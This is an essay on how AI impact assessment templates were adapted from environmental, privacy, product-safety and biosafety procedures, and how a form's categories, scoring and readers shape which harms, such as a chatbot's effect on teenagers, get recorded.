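# How Borrowed Compliance Templates Shape Which AI Risks Get Noticed

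## What assessment templates are and where AI's came from

An assessment template is a fixed set of questions, categories and scoring or sign-off rules that an assessor must follow. Governments and companies use templates to judge projects and products before they go ahead, such as a pipeline, a tax database or a new model of lift. Since the late 2010s they have also used them for artificial intelligence, and most of the AI templates took their structure from an older field. Lawmakers and researchers adapted environmental impact statements, privacy assessments and product-safety certification, while the companies that build the most capable AI models adapted the containment levels of biology laboratories. Borrowing saved a lot of work, but it may also have shaped what assessors look for, since questions first written for oil spills or leaked records can lead them towards the AI harms that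 most resemble those.

### One form and its consequence

Canada's federal departments must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they start using an automated decision system. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, completed on an older version of the form, covers a machine-learning model for unemployment insurance. New information about a claim triggers a recalculation of the benefit, and officials had a backlog of these recalculations. About 300,000 arrive in a normal year, and more than 1.7 million arrived during the pandemic. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the programme can close the cases with no predicted change and officers can work on the rest.

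One question was "Will the Automated Decision System use personal information as input data?" The department answered yes, which added four points to the project's score. It rated the effect on the economic interests of the people affected as "little to no impact", which added one. It explained that the model correctly spots unchanged claims 90% of the time, and that in the worst case the model would mark someone's claim as unchanged when that person qualified for a higher benefit. The answers totalled 30 points, which put the project at Level 1, the lowest of four. At Level 1 a department needs no peer review and may let decisions stand without direct human involvement, though this department planned random manual checks. Peer review is compulsory from Level 2 upwards, under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

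A harm is auditable to the extent that an outsider can check it against records. An auditor could verify the answer about personal information by looking at the model's inputs. The answer about economic interests, which came from the department with the backlog to clear, is much less auditable because it is a forecast about other people's household budgets.

### Harm, impact and forum

A harm is damage that people, groups or society suffer or could suffer. In the Canadian case, it would be a household going without money the state owes it. An impact is what an assessment records to represent a harm, which in that case was a single point. *Assembling Accountability*, a study of impact assessment in five fields by the research institute Data & Society, uses hiring software to illustrate the distinction. The impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is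 unfair exclusion from the job.

Institutions need impacts because they can act only on what they can measure and attribute to a responsible party. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) call impacts "proxies" for harms and warn that they can diverge from what people experience. For example, a technical audit of facial recognition error rates would detect the false matches that lead to wrongful arrests, but not that some people stay away from protests because the cameras work well. Data & Society counts both as harms of the technology.

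The forum is the body that reads an assessment and can demand changes, such as a court, regulator or board. In 2014 Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. It hired consultants to document the soil, water, wildlife and archaeological remains, and to compare the plan with a smaller one and with no drilling at all. The forum was the Bureau of Land Management, which opened the document to public comment and could have refused the permit or asked for changes. By contrast, Nike commissioned a human rights assessment after allegations of child labour in its supply chain, and a company in that position chooses for itself which findings to act on. Data & Society does not count an arrangement with no outside body as accountability. That standard is strict, but it matters because without an outside reader, nobody has the standing to object that a template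 left something out.

### The fields that AI's assessors drew on

Environmental review exists to catch physical damage from a project. Its American supporters in the 1960s argued that federal agencies were neither able nor inclined to weigh the environmental effects of their own work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*. Senator Henry Jackson cited the Santa Barbara oil spill when he introduced the NEPA bill in February 1969, according to the Federal Highway Administration. At a hearing that April, the political scientist Lynton Caldwell pressed for an "action-forcing" mechanism, which became the environmental impact statement. Before any major federal action that significantly affects the environment, the responsible official must set out the expected effects, the unavoidable damage, the alternatives, the balance between short-term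 use and long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of resources. The Supreme Court has held that the Act does not require an agency to favour the environment once it has done the study, according to ACUS's *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from the US agency that studies administrative procedure. The guide adds that opponents can sue over a missing or inadequate statement, and that if they win, a court can halt the project until the agency complies.

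A privacy impact assessment reviews how a project collects, uses and protects personal information, with the aim of catching misuse. The method was itself partly borrowed from earlier ones. *Privacy impact assessment* (Clarke, 2009), a history of the method by a privacy consultant, traces it to the environmental impact statement and to the "technology assessment" that an office of the US Congress practised from 1972 to 1995, and dates its spread from the mid-1990s. According to the Department of Justice's *E-Government Act of 2002*, US federal agencies must carry out an assessment when they develop or buy technology that handles information in identifiable form, or substantially change technology they already have. The assessment covers what information the agency collects and why, who will receive it, what notice people get, and how the agency will secure it. A system that handles no identifiable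 records does not require an assessment under this rule, even if it can do considerable damage.

Product-safety law aims to prevent injuries from defective products. Before selling a lift, a toy or a pressure vessel in the European Union, a manufacturer must show that the product meets the legal requirements, through a procedure called conformity assessment, and then attach the CE mark. Legislators set essential requirements in general terms, and standards bodies turn them into technical specifications that engineers can test products against. Manufacturers assess many products themselves, but an independent body takes part when the product is more dangerous. The EU's common scheme for such laws is the New Legislative Framework. It works best for hazards that engineers already know and can reproduce in a test, such as an electric shock or a burst boiler.

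Biosafety levels grade laboratories from 1 to 4 by the containment their microbes require. AI companies followed this pattern in tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous models.

### The line of descent, 1969 to 2026

The AI instruments arrived late in this history and close together.

| Date | Instrument | Older model behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 1969 (law from 1 January 1970) | National Environmental Policy Act, the first US federal statute to use impact statements | None in federal law |
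| Mid-1990s | Spread of privacy impact assessments | Environmental impact statement; technology assessment |
| 2002 | E-Government Act, which made them compulsory for US federal agencies | Privacy impact assessment |
| 2008 | New Legislative Framework (EU) | The EU's product-safety laws of the 1980s |
| 2016 (applied from 2018) | Data protection impact assessment (DPIA), under Article 35 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR | Privacy impact assessment |
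| 2018 | The AI Now Institute's proposal for algorithmic impact assessments in public agencies | Chiefly the environmental impact statement |
| April 2019 | Canada's compulsory Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Impact assessment, combined with administrative law and privacy rules |
| 2021 (proposal), 2024 (in force) | EU AI Act, with conformity assessments and a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) | Product-safety certification; for the FRIA, data protection and human rights assessment |
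| September 2023 | Anthropic's AI Safety Levels | Biosafety levels |
| 2023 to 2026 | Frontier safety frameworks: AI developers' published plans for limiting severe risks from their most capable models | Biosafety levels in Anthropic's case; mixed elsewhere |

These lineages overlap more than a table can show. In *Obligations to assess*, Oduro, Moss and Metcalf (2022) compared the draft EU AI Act, which has its roots in product law, with the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill that descends from impact assessment. They found that the two would require developers to do much the same tracking of a system during development and after release.

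The templates that AI assessments draw on have also changed over time, so a template's first draft need not fix its content permanently. In May 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled that environmental review need not cover upstream or downstream projects that are separate in time or place from the one under review. In January 2026 the White House's environmental council finalized the repeal of its government-wide rules for impact statements. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program lists both changes among many that have narrowed the process. The statute survives, but AI designers who cite American environmental review as a model usually have in mind a broader version than the one now in force. The Canadian form has changed too. The World Privacy Forum (2024) describes repeated revisions of its criteria and scoring since 2019, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact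 Assessment tool* had reached 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation by May 2026.

### Why designers borrow

The reason Watkins and colleagues state most plainly is speed. A legislature would need years to specify what every automated system may and may not do, and the technology would have changed by then. With an assessment, lawmakers can require the inquiry now and leave the standards to an agency. Data & Society makes the related point that the law need not explain scientifically how the systems work, as long as it requires someone to find out and answer for the results.

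Environmental consultancies, privacy officers and product-testing bodies already have methods, training and clients, so they can work with a new form from the first day if it resembles the old one. Such a form also fits more easily into existing law. A Canadian department filling in the algorithmic form, for example, must consult its legal services unit, and it earns a mitigation point if it has completed a privacy impact assessment.

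Political acceptability is harder to document, but the history suggests it played a part. The Senate passed its version of the environmental bill unanimously in July 1969. Opponents give up less under a duty to study and disclose than under a ban, and people with quite different aims can support such a duty. Data & Society lists justice, compliance, performance and "obfuscation through bureaucracy" among the meanings that impact assessment has for different users. Watkins and colleagues cite critics who see it as a way to dress up self-regulation. The favorable and critical views may each be right about different cases, since a process vague enough to win wide support leaves much for later designers to decide.

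AI assessment has also borrowed individual measurements, including the four-fifths rule from US discrimination law. Under this rule of thumb, a disadvantaged group's selection rate is suspect if it is below 80% of the advantaged group's rate. If an automated screen passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 35/50, or 0.7, which is below the threshold. Oduro and colleagues report that this rule and close variants became the dominant model of discrimination in algorithmic fairness research, open-source tools and technology companies, despite lacking a clear empirical basis. The rule suits machine learning because a program can calculate the ratio and adjust the system until it passes, but a passing ratio doesn't help a woman whom the software rejects for a bad reason.

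### Steering, or the same choice anyway?

The inherited structure of AI assessments may have steered attention to harms that were already familiar and easy to audit, or designers may have picked the same harms whatever they had started from. The four-fifths rule is consistent with both explanations. It came with the borrowed template, but employers also had to obey discrimination law and would have measured something like it anyway. Some harms also get attention because they are more severe, and others because they are cheaper to measure. Companies have an obvious incentive to prefer questions they can answer cheaply and favourably.

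These explanations lead to different expectations. If a form's structure matters in its own right, assessors should find different harms when they apply forms derived from different templates to the same system, and gaps should persist even where the missing harm is grave and checking for it would cost little. If law or money mostly determines which harms assessors find, changing the form should make little difference until the law or the money changes too.

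The wording of templates is often too broad to determine which risks get noticed. The Senate Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs' report on the 1969 bill, *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (1969), deals mostly with polluted air and water, eroding soil and vanishing species, but it also names city conditions that damage "social and psychological well-being". The bill required agencies to find ways of weighing values that nobody had yet quantified. If environmental review later concentrated on what field surveys can count, the bill's wording did not require it to.

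The Canadian form is broad too. It has questions about data, dignity and autonomy, health, and the sustainability of ecosystems, the last perhaps a holdover from environmental review. Employment and Social Development Canada answered "little to no impact" to all the questions outside data. It justified its answers on health and ecosystems with the same sentence, which said that a smaller inventory of claims would free officers for other work. The low scores may well be correct for a model that sorts benefit claims, and one form from one department proves little about the rest. Still, the repeated sentence is a reason to check what assessors wrote under a question before counting that harm as examined.

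## How a form's questions filter the risks it records

A risk can drop out of an assessment at six steps: when a rule determines whether an assessment is required, when the assessor decides what to examine, when the form lists the harms to consider, when the assessor tries to measure them, when the answers are converted into scores, and when somebody reads the result. In an invented example, a company is about to launch a companion chatbot, a program that acts as a friend, for users aged 13 to 17. Thieves might steal the conversations it stores. Some of the teenagers might come to depend on it emotionally, and lose sleep or drop their friends. An employee has to assess the chatbot using a privacy form that the company's lawyers have adapted for AI products.

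### A companion chatbot goes through the form

Under the company's rules, any new product that collects personal information needs an assessment. The chatbot collects plenty, so both risks can still be considered when the assessment begins. But dependence can be considered only because the chatbot happens to collect data. If it ran entirely on the user's phone and sent nothing back, the company would have no form to fill in, but the teenagers could become just as attached. Similarly, if the company later makes the chatbot warmer and has it message users who have been away for a day, it collects no new kind of data, and nobody reopens the assessment. A form for automated decisions might never have applied, since a companion doesn't decide anything about its users. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) puts the definition of an "automated decision system"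 first among the contents of an assessment and treats drawing boundaries around such systems as a separate challenge.

The assessor also limits what gets assessed by choosing the unit, which could be a project, a dataset, a product or a model. On this form, the unit is the company's handling of personal data, meaning what it collects, where it keeps the data and who can open it. A leak is a failure of that handling. Dependence, by contrast, grows over months from several things together, including a language model rented from a supplier, the personality the writers gave the character, and the timing of the notifications. The supplier may assess its model and the company its database without anyone assessing the combination.

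The form lists unauthorised access, excessive collection, inaccurate records and keeping data for too long. The leak fits under unauthorised access, but dependence fits none of these categories. Many assessors would leave it out, but suppose this one is conscientious and writes it in a box for other risks. A longer list would have made that easier, though it could not include harms that nobody has thought of. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee feared that this group of harms is "quite large", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Dependence is not one of them, since anyone who designs an artificial friend can foresee that some users will grow attached to it.

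Dependence is harder to measure than the leak. For the leak, the employee can count the stored conversations, check the encryption, list the staff who have access and hire someone to try to break in. For dependence, the company has figures on minutes per day and on how many users return, but it also uses these to measure commercial success. A girl who talks to the chatbot for two hours a night may be dependent on it or practising her English. To tell the difference, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar teenagers who don't have the app. The launch is in three weeks, so the employee writes "no evidence at present".

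Canada's questionnaire adds up points, but this form multiplies likelihood by severity, each on a scale from 1 to 5. A risk that scores 10 or more needs a plan before launch. The employee gives the leak 3 for likelihood, because similar companies have lost data, and 4 for severity, which makes 12. Likelihood depends on recorded incidents, and nobody has recorded any for dependence, so its likelihood is 1 and its score can't exceed 5. This rule about missing evidence, which nobody wrote with teenagers in mind, determines the outcome. If the instructions had set unknown likelihoods at 3, dependence with a severity of 4 would also have scored 12.

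The finished form goes to the head of security and might later reach a data protection regulator. Either could insist on encryption or on deleting old conversations. Remedies for dependence, such as a limit on late-night messages, are up to a product team that doesn't read the form and is judged on how long users stay in the app. The teenagers and their parents don't read the form either. *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2023) argues that assessments could give the public procedural rights where courts don't recognise algorithmic harms. For that to work, the public would need standing to sue and a way to see and contest both the company's documents and the forum's judgments.

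If the form had included a line about children's mental health, dependence would have fit the list of harms without help from a conscientious employee. The missing data, the scoring rule and the choice of readers would still have made it less likely to be noticed.

### Why some harms are easier to detect

The employee in this story did nothing dishonest. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) explains why honest answers can still leave such gaps. Impacts are only proxies for harms, and the two can differ widely. An environmental assessor, for example, estimates how much pollution a project would add to a river but does not directly measure illness, ruined crops or the loss of a clean river to enjoy.

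A proxy can still work well if experts can connect it to the harm. In the river case, a chemist knows how a toxin moves through groundwater, a clinician knows what it does to the body, and a developmental psychologist knows how it affects children's learning. The chatbot case would similarly need someone who can read usage logs, someone who can tell heavy use from dependence, and a clinician who knows what dependence does to a 14-year-old. A company that staffs its assessments with privacy lawyers and security engineers has the expertise for only the first of these steps.

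Metcalf and colleagues also discuss a case in which the proxy is built into the software. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a model to help staff choose which reports of child abuse to investigate in person. The model predicts whether someone will refer the child again if staff screen the report out, and whether the county will place the child in foster care if they screen it in. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks objected that both outcomes are actions by agencies, not abuse itself. If the county has historically been quicker to remove children from some families than from others, the model learns to predict higher risk for those families, even if their children are in no more danger. An assessor who checked only how accurately the model predicts removals would be adding a second proxy to the first.

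Metcalf and colleagues argue that the harms most likely to be detected are those with the best-developed metrics. Researchers on algorithmic fairness have built many tools for finding statistical disparities between groups. In the United States, this work has concentrated on the groups protected by Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. That list leaves out some kinds of discrimination, and discrimination is only one kind of algorithmic harm. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this narrow focus partly to companies that wanted to limit their liability and agencies that wanted to demonstrate compliance. The tools available to an assessor therefore reflect earlier laws and budgets.

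People can also take false comfort from a number. Risk assessments helped set limits for lead exposure, but scientists later found that levels within those limits had damaged children's thinking and behaviour. But harms with good metrics do get repaired. Joy Buolamwini's Gender Shades project measured how commercial facial recognition systems performed on different faces and found the worst results for dark-skinned women. In a follow-up a year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found significantly less bias in the systems the project had tested than in those it had not. This counts considerably in favour of measurable categories, since a vaguer complaint about unfairness would probably not have achieved as much.

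Metcalf and colleagues describe a circular problem they call the assessor's regress. People detect algorithmic harms by conducting an assessment, and they judge the assessment adequate if it detects the possible harms, but they find out what those harms are by conducting an assessment. The idea comes from the sociologist of science Harry Collins, who described an "experimenter's regress" in which scientists trust a result because it came from a good instrument, and trust the instrument because it gives good results. Someone reading only the chatbot company's file would be unable to tell whether the product had no dependence problem or the form had no entry for one.

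To escape this regress, they propose a forum with real authority, in which regulators, the company, outside investigators and the people affected decide together which harms belong in the assessment. In their view, none of them can do it alone. A regulator lacks access to the affected communities and the research, a company tends to accept its own definition of compliance, and an outside auditor can't see the design documents or order changes. This is a persuasive account of who has the authority to fix a form. But the regress argument goes too far if it means that only another assessment can expose a gap. Gender Shades was an outside audit. Doctors, parents, journalists and plaintiffs can all discover harms without using an impact assessment, and their discoveries provide an independent check on what a form contains.

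### How organisations come to define compliance

A forum is a weaker safeguard if the organisation it assesses has already shaped its idea of a good answer. The socio-legal scholar Lauren Edelman called this process legal endogeneity. When a law is vague, compliance staff interpret it, usually with their employer's interests in mind, and set up matching policies and procedures. Courts come to accept these as proof that the organisation obeys the law, so the organisations the law was meant to control partly determine what it means.

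Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory in *When organizations rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more inclined to infer from the mere presence of grievance procedures, evaluations or anti-harassment policies that an employer had not discriminated. They deferred most when plaintiffs had little power and when the legal theory required a ruling on features of the organisation that nobody could observe. If AI regulators behave the same way, they will give completed forms the most weight where harms are hardest to see.

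In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) found this process in privacy compliance through interviews with engineers, privacy staff and vendors. A deputy general counsel said that many of the privacy risk programmes he had seen dealt with risks to the organisation, such as fines, lawsuits and damaging publicity. He and the others in this small group of interviewees knew that "risk" in the GDPR means risk to the individual. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". When the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, required outside assessments of Google's privacy programme, one report echoed the wording of the Commission's order and cited Google's own answers as evidence.

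The shift from people's risks to the company's risks would clearly separate the two chatbot harms. Both a leak and dependence hurt the teenagers, but a leak also exposes the company to fines and bad press, while dependence may increase its revenue. Waldman concedes that talking about corporate risk is useful, because a possible fine of 4% of global revenue gets executives to take privacy seriously. His view of the paperwork varies in tone. In Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), he calls impact assessments, among other things, "really just window dressing", while the article itself accepts that checklists and policies are not a problem in themselves and that many companies take them seriously.

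Legal endogeneity could narrow even an assessment that borrowed nothing, so it does not by itself support the idea that borrowed templates matter. But borrowing can help a procedure gain acceptance. Waldman defines symbolic structures as ones that seem legitimate at once because they resemble forms the law already approves. *The endogeneity of legal regulation*, an earlier study of grievance procedures, likewise holds that courts recognise structures that mimic legal ones. A company with a new kind of product therefore has a reason to prefer a form that looks like a privacy assessment, whether or not privacy is the main danger. *Beyond Endogeneity (2014)*, however, presents firms and regulators as constructing the meaning of open-ended rules together, which leaves regulators some room to push a form towards harms that companies would rather ignore.

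Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, studied a related change. Organisations made themselves auditable by creating numerical measures of performance, and these measures affected how people worked. According to the research summary in REF's *Reforming auditing and risk management to improve governance*, value-for-money auditing was supposed to examine whether policies were effective but tended to concentrate on measurable outputs and cost-efficiency. Critics asked how such effects persist, and Power (2024) replied in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* with a model in which the audit trail itself helps to form the organisation. Under this model, the chatbot company would gradually accumulate excellent records of staff training and deleted conversations, and its staff would come to equate those records with safety.

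Whole industries end up with similar forms. DiMaggio and Powell, in *The iron cage revisited* (2000), a reprint of a 1983 article in organisational sociology, distinguish three processes that make organisations alike. Coercive pressure comes from those they depend on. For example, an app store may refuse to list the chatbot without a privacy review. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. The company doesn't know how to assess an artificial friend, so it copies a larger rival's form. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because privacy officers who trained on the same courses bring the same methods to every employer. The longer organisations use a form, the harder it is to change, which political scientists call path dependence. *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* similarly argues that repetition makes privacy impact assessments and other routines seem like what privacy law is,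 so people stop seeing other options. If ten companies use the same form, nine may have copied it from the first, so its popularity is poor evidence that it suits the product.

### Four tests of the borrowing claim

These theories make it plausible that a borrowed form narrows attention. Four comparisons could show whether it does.

To test whether a form's coverage was borrowed, a researcher could compare its categories with those of the older template and with harms recorded in complaints, court cases and incident reports. If the chatbot company's form matches a privacy assessment line by line while half the complaints about companion chatbots concern something else, that is some evidence of borrowing. But records of harm are biased too, since a company may have to announce a data leak, while nobody announces that a teenager has become dependent on a chatbot. A form could also resemble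 a privacy assessment simply because it follows legislation that does. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners (2024)* compares its template with those from Microsoft, the software company Credo AI, the Ada Lovelace Institute and NIST, the US standards agency. The paper presents close alignment with legislation as an advantage because such alignment makes companies easier to compare.

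*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) comes closest to testing whether assessors using different forms find different risks in the same system. It gave 38 students roles in an imaginary organisation, such as product manager or machine-learning scientist, and had each team complete one of three prominent assessment forms. Each team considered either a general-purpose video chatbot or a version for screening job candidates. The answers gave preliminary evidence that the forms can influence which risks people perceive. However, an even split would leave only about six students for each pairing of form and chatbot, so one perceptive student could make a form look better than it is. The students also had no employer to protect and no real users to ask.

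Whole forms differ in length, layout and guidance as well as ancestry, so a stricter test of whether the form affects the findings would change only one thing. It would randomly give half of a large group of assessors the chatbot company's current form and the other half the same form with one added question about emotional effects on users. The system, the law and the time allowed would stay the same. If the added question led more assessors to mention dependence, the omission had mattered. If nearly everyone using the current form had already mentioned dependence in the box for other risks, the list would matter much less than its critics suppose. Revisions to official forms offer a rougher version of this test, because laws, staff and public concerns tend to change along with the form.

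*Do harms found by other routes fall outside the form's categories?* The researcher starts with harms that journalists, courts or clinics have uncovered, then checks the assessment for them, as critics did with a human rights assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar. A missed harm counts against the form only if somebody could reasonably have foreseen it at the time. If the form had the right category and the assessor wrote "little to no impact" beside it, the list of harms was adequate and the failure lies in the measurement, the scoring or the person answering.

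### Other explanations for the same gap

Even a clear pattern would have possible explanations other than borrowing. Each one below could account for a chatbot assessment that records the leak and omits dependence, and each predicts something that borrowing alone does not.

| Explanation | How it would produce the gap | What would favour it over borrowing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal mandate | The company has a legal duty to guard against leaks and, where it operates, none to check for dependence | Findings change when the law changes, whichever form assessors use |
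| Severity | A leak could expose thousands of teenagers to blackmail, while dependence might be mild for most of them | Experts who have never seen the form rank the two harms in the same order |
| Difficulty of measurement | Engineers can test a database in days, but dependence takes months to establish | Assessors leave dependence blank even when the form lists it, and fill it in once a good measure exists |
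| Cost | A proper study of dependence would cost more than the rest of the assessment | Assessors cover dependence when somebody else pays |
| Incentives | A leak loses the company money, and dependence may earn it some | Outsiders with the same form and data report dependence where the company's staff do not |

Severity is the only one of the five that would make the gap harmless. If dependence is mild and rare, an assessor with limited time should focus on the leak, and a form that encourages this works as it should. But nobody can tell from the form's scores whether dependence is mild and rare, because the likelihood score of 1 came from a lack of records.

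The other explanations are difficult to separate, partly because they reinforce one another over time. Anti-discrimination law gave companies a reason to pay for fairness metrics, and those metrics then made discrimination cheap to measure, so a later form might include it because of law, cost or imitation. Metcalf and colleagues call the result "legal and technical debt". A researcher who looks only at today's forms will see all three influences at once. Cases where the explanations predict different outcomes are more useful. For example, asking whether a chatbot discourages users from logging off costs almost nothing to add to a form, and the answer takes an afternoon to check. If forms from the privacy tradition still omit the question, cost and difficulty are poor explanations.

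Incentives are harder to rule out, because the company usually has the evidence. Selbst points out in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that an assessment relies on expertise and information that only a project's creators have, so they inevitably have some discretion and the assessment needs their willing cooperation. The employee who gets the extra question about logging off can answer it truthfully, and the product team can still keep the late-night messages. Any test therefore has to record separately whether assessors wrote the harm down and whether the company changed the product. A better form might greatly improve how well harms are recorded without leading to any more product changes.

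## Environmental impact statements as the model for algorithmic impact assessment

Unlike the chatbot company's process, American environmental review lets members of the public see an agency's assessment, comment on it and sue over what it leaves out. Two proposals applied this arrangement to software. *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (Selbst, 2017) argued that police departments should write "algorithmic impact statements", modeled on environmental impact statements, before adopting predictive technology. In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, published a broader scheme by Reisman and colleagues for all public agencies. They conceded that environmental statements had not solved environmental degradation, but credited them with making federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informing the public about complicated science.

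### How a project goes through review

Suppose a state wants federal money to build a highway through a poor neighbourhood. This section describes the process that the AI proposals drew on between 2017 and 2021, before the cuts of 2025 and 2026.

A proposed action, such as building a highway, falls under the National Environmental Policy Act if it receives federal funding or requires a federal permit. As Selbst points out in his later article on the "institutional view", private companies have therefore been doing impact assessments for as long as governments have.

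The assessor then needs a baseline, which is often the future without the road. Data & Society describes an impact as the difference between two or more possible outcomes. If 6,000 vehicles a day pass a school now, and in ten years 8,000 would pass it without the road and 20,000 with it, the impact in ten years is 12,000 vehicles a day. The assessor also compares the plan with other reasonable alternatives, such as a different route, a narrower road or a bus line. One statement may cover effects as different as chemical pollution, sediment in waterways, damaged archaeological sites, traffic, public health and lost habitat.

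The agency publishes a draft, invites comments and responds to them in a final version. Opponents can then go to court. *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) lists the arguments that plaintiffs use: the assessment ignored a significant effect, it measured one badly, or the agency should have chosen a less harmful alternative. Judges often decide these cases by asking whether the agency followed proper scientific procedure, rather than settling the science themselves. The argument about alternatives is the hardest to win, because the Act does not dictate what an agency decides.

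A project that follows previously accepted environmental practices can submit a much shorter document than a full statement, which can run to hundreds of pages. This gives developers a reason to reduce damage early and avoid the cost of a full statement. Selbst suggests a similar arrangement for AI, in which a company that builds its system in ways already judged adequate could skip the full assessment. This would save a lot of work, but it would also reward companies for dealing with harms already recorded. New kinds of harm have no accepted solution, and a company that skipped the full assessment would have little reason to look for them.

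### What the AI proposals copied, changed and dropped

| Step in environmental review | Reisman and colleagues, 2018 | Selbst, 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed action | Changed: any automated decision system that a public agency uses or plans to use, under the agency's own published definition | Changed: a police department's adoption of predictive technology |
| Baseline | Dropped as a separate requirement | Difficult: the data needed to measure bias often don't exist |
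| Alternatives | Dropped | Copied, as part of the environmental model he follows |
| Expected effects | Changed: fairness, justice, due process and bias | Changed: effectiveness and discrimination |
| Public comment | Copied | Copied |
| Challenge and outcome | Copied and strengthened: the public could go to an oversight body or a court, and could block a system that fails to benefit affected communities | Copied in being mainly procedural: a department determined to discriminate could still do so |

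Neither proposal copied the list of environmental effects. Reisman and colleagues warned that research on algorithmic bias had focused on "harms of allocation", such as refusing someone a mortgage, and told agencies to consider harms of representation as well. Their example was Google's photo software, which had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. This counts against a simple version of the borrowing claim, in which the new template repeats the old one's categories.

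Dropping the comparison of alternatives matters more. An agency that assesses only the software it wants to buy can find it acceptable without asking whether hiring more staff would do less damage. Reisman and colleagues do require the agency to explain why the system will have a net positive effect on the communities concerned. That implies a comparison, but the agency can choose what to compare the system with.

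The missing baseline is harder to fix, as Selbst shows with a hypothetical based on Chicago's "heat list" of the 400 people most likely to be involved in a shooting. Suppose 95% of the names, or 380, belong to Black men, in a city where 33% of residents are Black, and an all-knowing observer could tell us that an accurate list would be 45% Black men, or 180 names. The system's bias would then account for 200 names. The remaining gap, between 45% and 33%, would reflect real differences in who is involved in violence, and people disagree about whether acting on those differences is discrimination. But no such observer exists, and police records are an unreliable baseline because they partly reflect where officers have patrolled. A traffic engineer, by contrast, can count cars before a highway opens.

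Comparing alternatives would help somewhat. A department could run two programs on the same records and see that one list is 95% Black men and the other 70%, even without knowing the correct figure. It would still have to judge which program predicts better, using the same skewed records. But it would know that the available programs differ, which it could not learn by assessing only one.

### Software that doesn't behave like a project

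Some uses of AI, like a highway project, have a definite location, a responsible organization and a start date. The data company Palantir gave its analytics platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. After journalists revealed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract expire. Reisman and colleagues argue that an assessment before deployment would have led to a more rigorous review and possibly a refusal. They propose that assessments cover gifts and grants as well as purchases, because police forces have acquired technology in all these ways.

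The Los Angeles police used PredPol, a program that predicts where property crimes will happen, for about a decade. They dropped it in the spring of 2020 after years of local resistance and national criticism, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. Critics can sometimes get rid of a system without an impact statement, but one written at the start could have raised the question of racial bias ten years earlier.

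Some systems have no obvious boundary. Reisman and colleagues want agencies to assess software that assigns children to schools, but not the spell-checker an official uses on meeting notes. They also insist that a "system" includes its training data, the history of discrimination where it operates, and the people who act on its results. A definition borrowed from another field can easily omit some of this. The EU's data protection law defines profiling as evaluating individuals, but Reisman and colleagues note that some predictive policing tools forecast crime by location instead. Those tools could send more officers into a Black neighbourhood without profiling anyone under that definition.

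Software also changes after launch. Reisman and colleagues therefore went beyond the environmental model by proposing that agencies renew each assessment on a regular schedule, perhaps every two years, and open systems to outside researchers soon after deployment. An agency could file a minimal update if nothing significant had changed. But if a product is built on a rented language model, the supplier may replace that model several times in two years. Selbst looks instead for "pause points" in development, when a company can stop and report what it has decided. This fits software better than a fixed schedule does, but somebody still has to decide which changes are big enough to require a report.

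A different problem arises when many organizations use the same system, because a harm can be small in each assessment and large overall. Suppose three employers use three different screening programs, each of which wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that all three will reject the same qualified person is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. If the employers instead rent the same program, and it gives the same answer every time, all three will reject the same one in 20 qualified applicants. Each employer's assessment would report a 5% error rate in both cases.

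Environmental assessors also deal with cumulative harm, but they can look for it in a particular place. According to Data & Society, a statement for a single project may consider how fairly past environmental harms have been distributed across local communities, so an assessor can notice that a proposed factory would be a neighbourhood's fourth. The people a hiring program rejects don't all live in one neighbourhood, and Data & Society describes the effects of algorithms as widely distributed, uneven and often opaque, which makes them difficult to attribute to any one organisation.

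Reisman and colleagues offer a partial remedy by requiring each agency to publish a list of all its automated systems. A researcher could compare several lists and find that ten agencies depend on the same supplier. But the scheme doesn't require anyone to add up the effects, and it doesn't cover private employers. Federal permits extend environmental review to private drilling and construction, whereas a company didn't need a federal permit to sell hiring software in 2018.

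### Harms that nobody foresees

Christian Sandvig, who studies algorithms and their social effects, raised a more basic objection when he told Canadian legislators that the group of unforeseeable harms may be "quite large". According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he thought that algorithmic impact assessments draw on environmental ones and assume that an assessment is possible. Many computing scandals involved results that nobody would have wanted. Sandvig acknowledged that an assessment might have made some developers think harder and build something different, but he doubted that anyone could have foreseen all of these results.

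The objection is reasonable, though an outcome nobody wanted may still have been foreseeable. Nobody at Google wanted its photo software to insult Black users, but a team that tested it on enough pictures of Black people would probably have found the problem. The objection is stronger for harms that appear only after millions of people have changed their habits around a product, because no test before launch can reproduce that.

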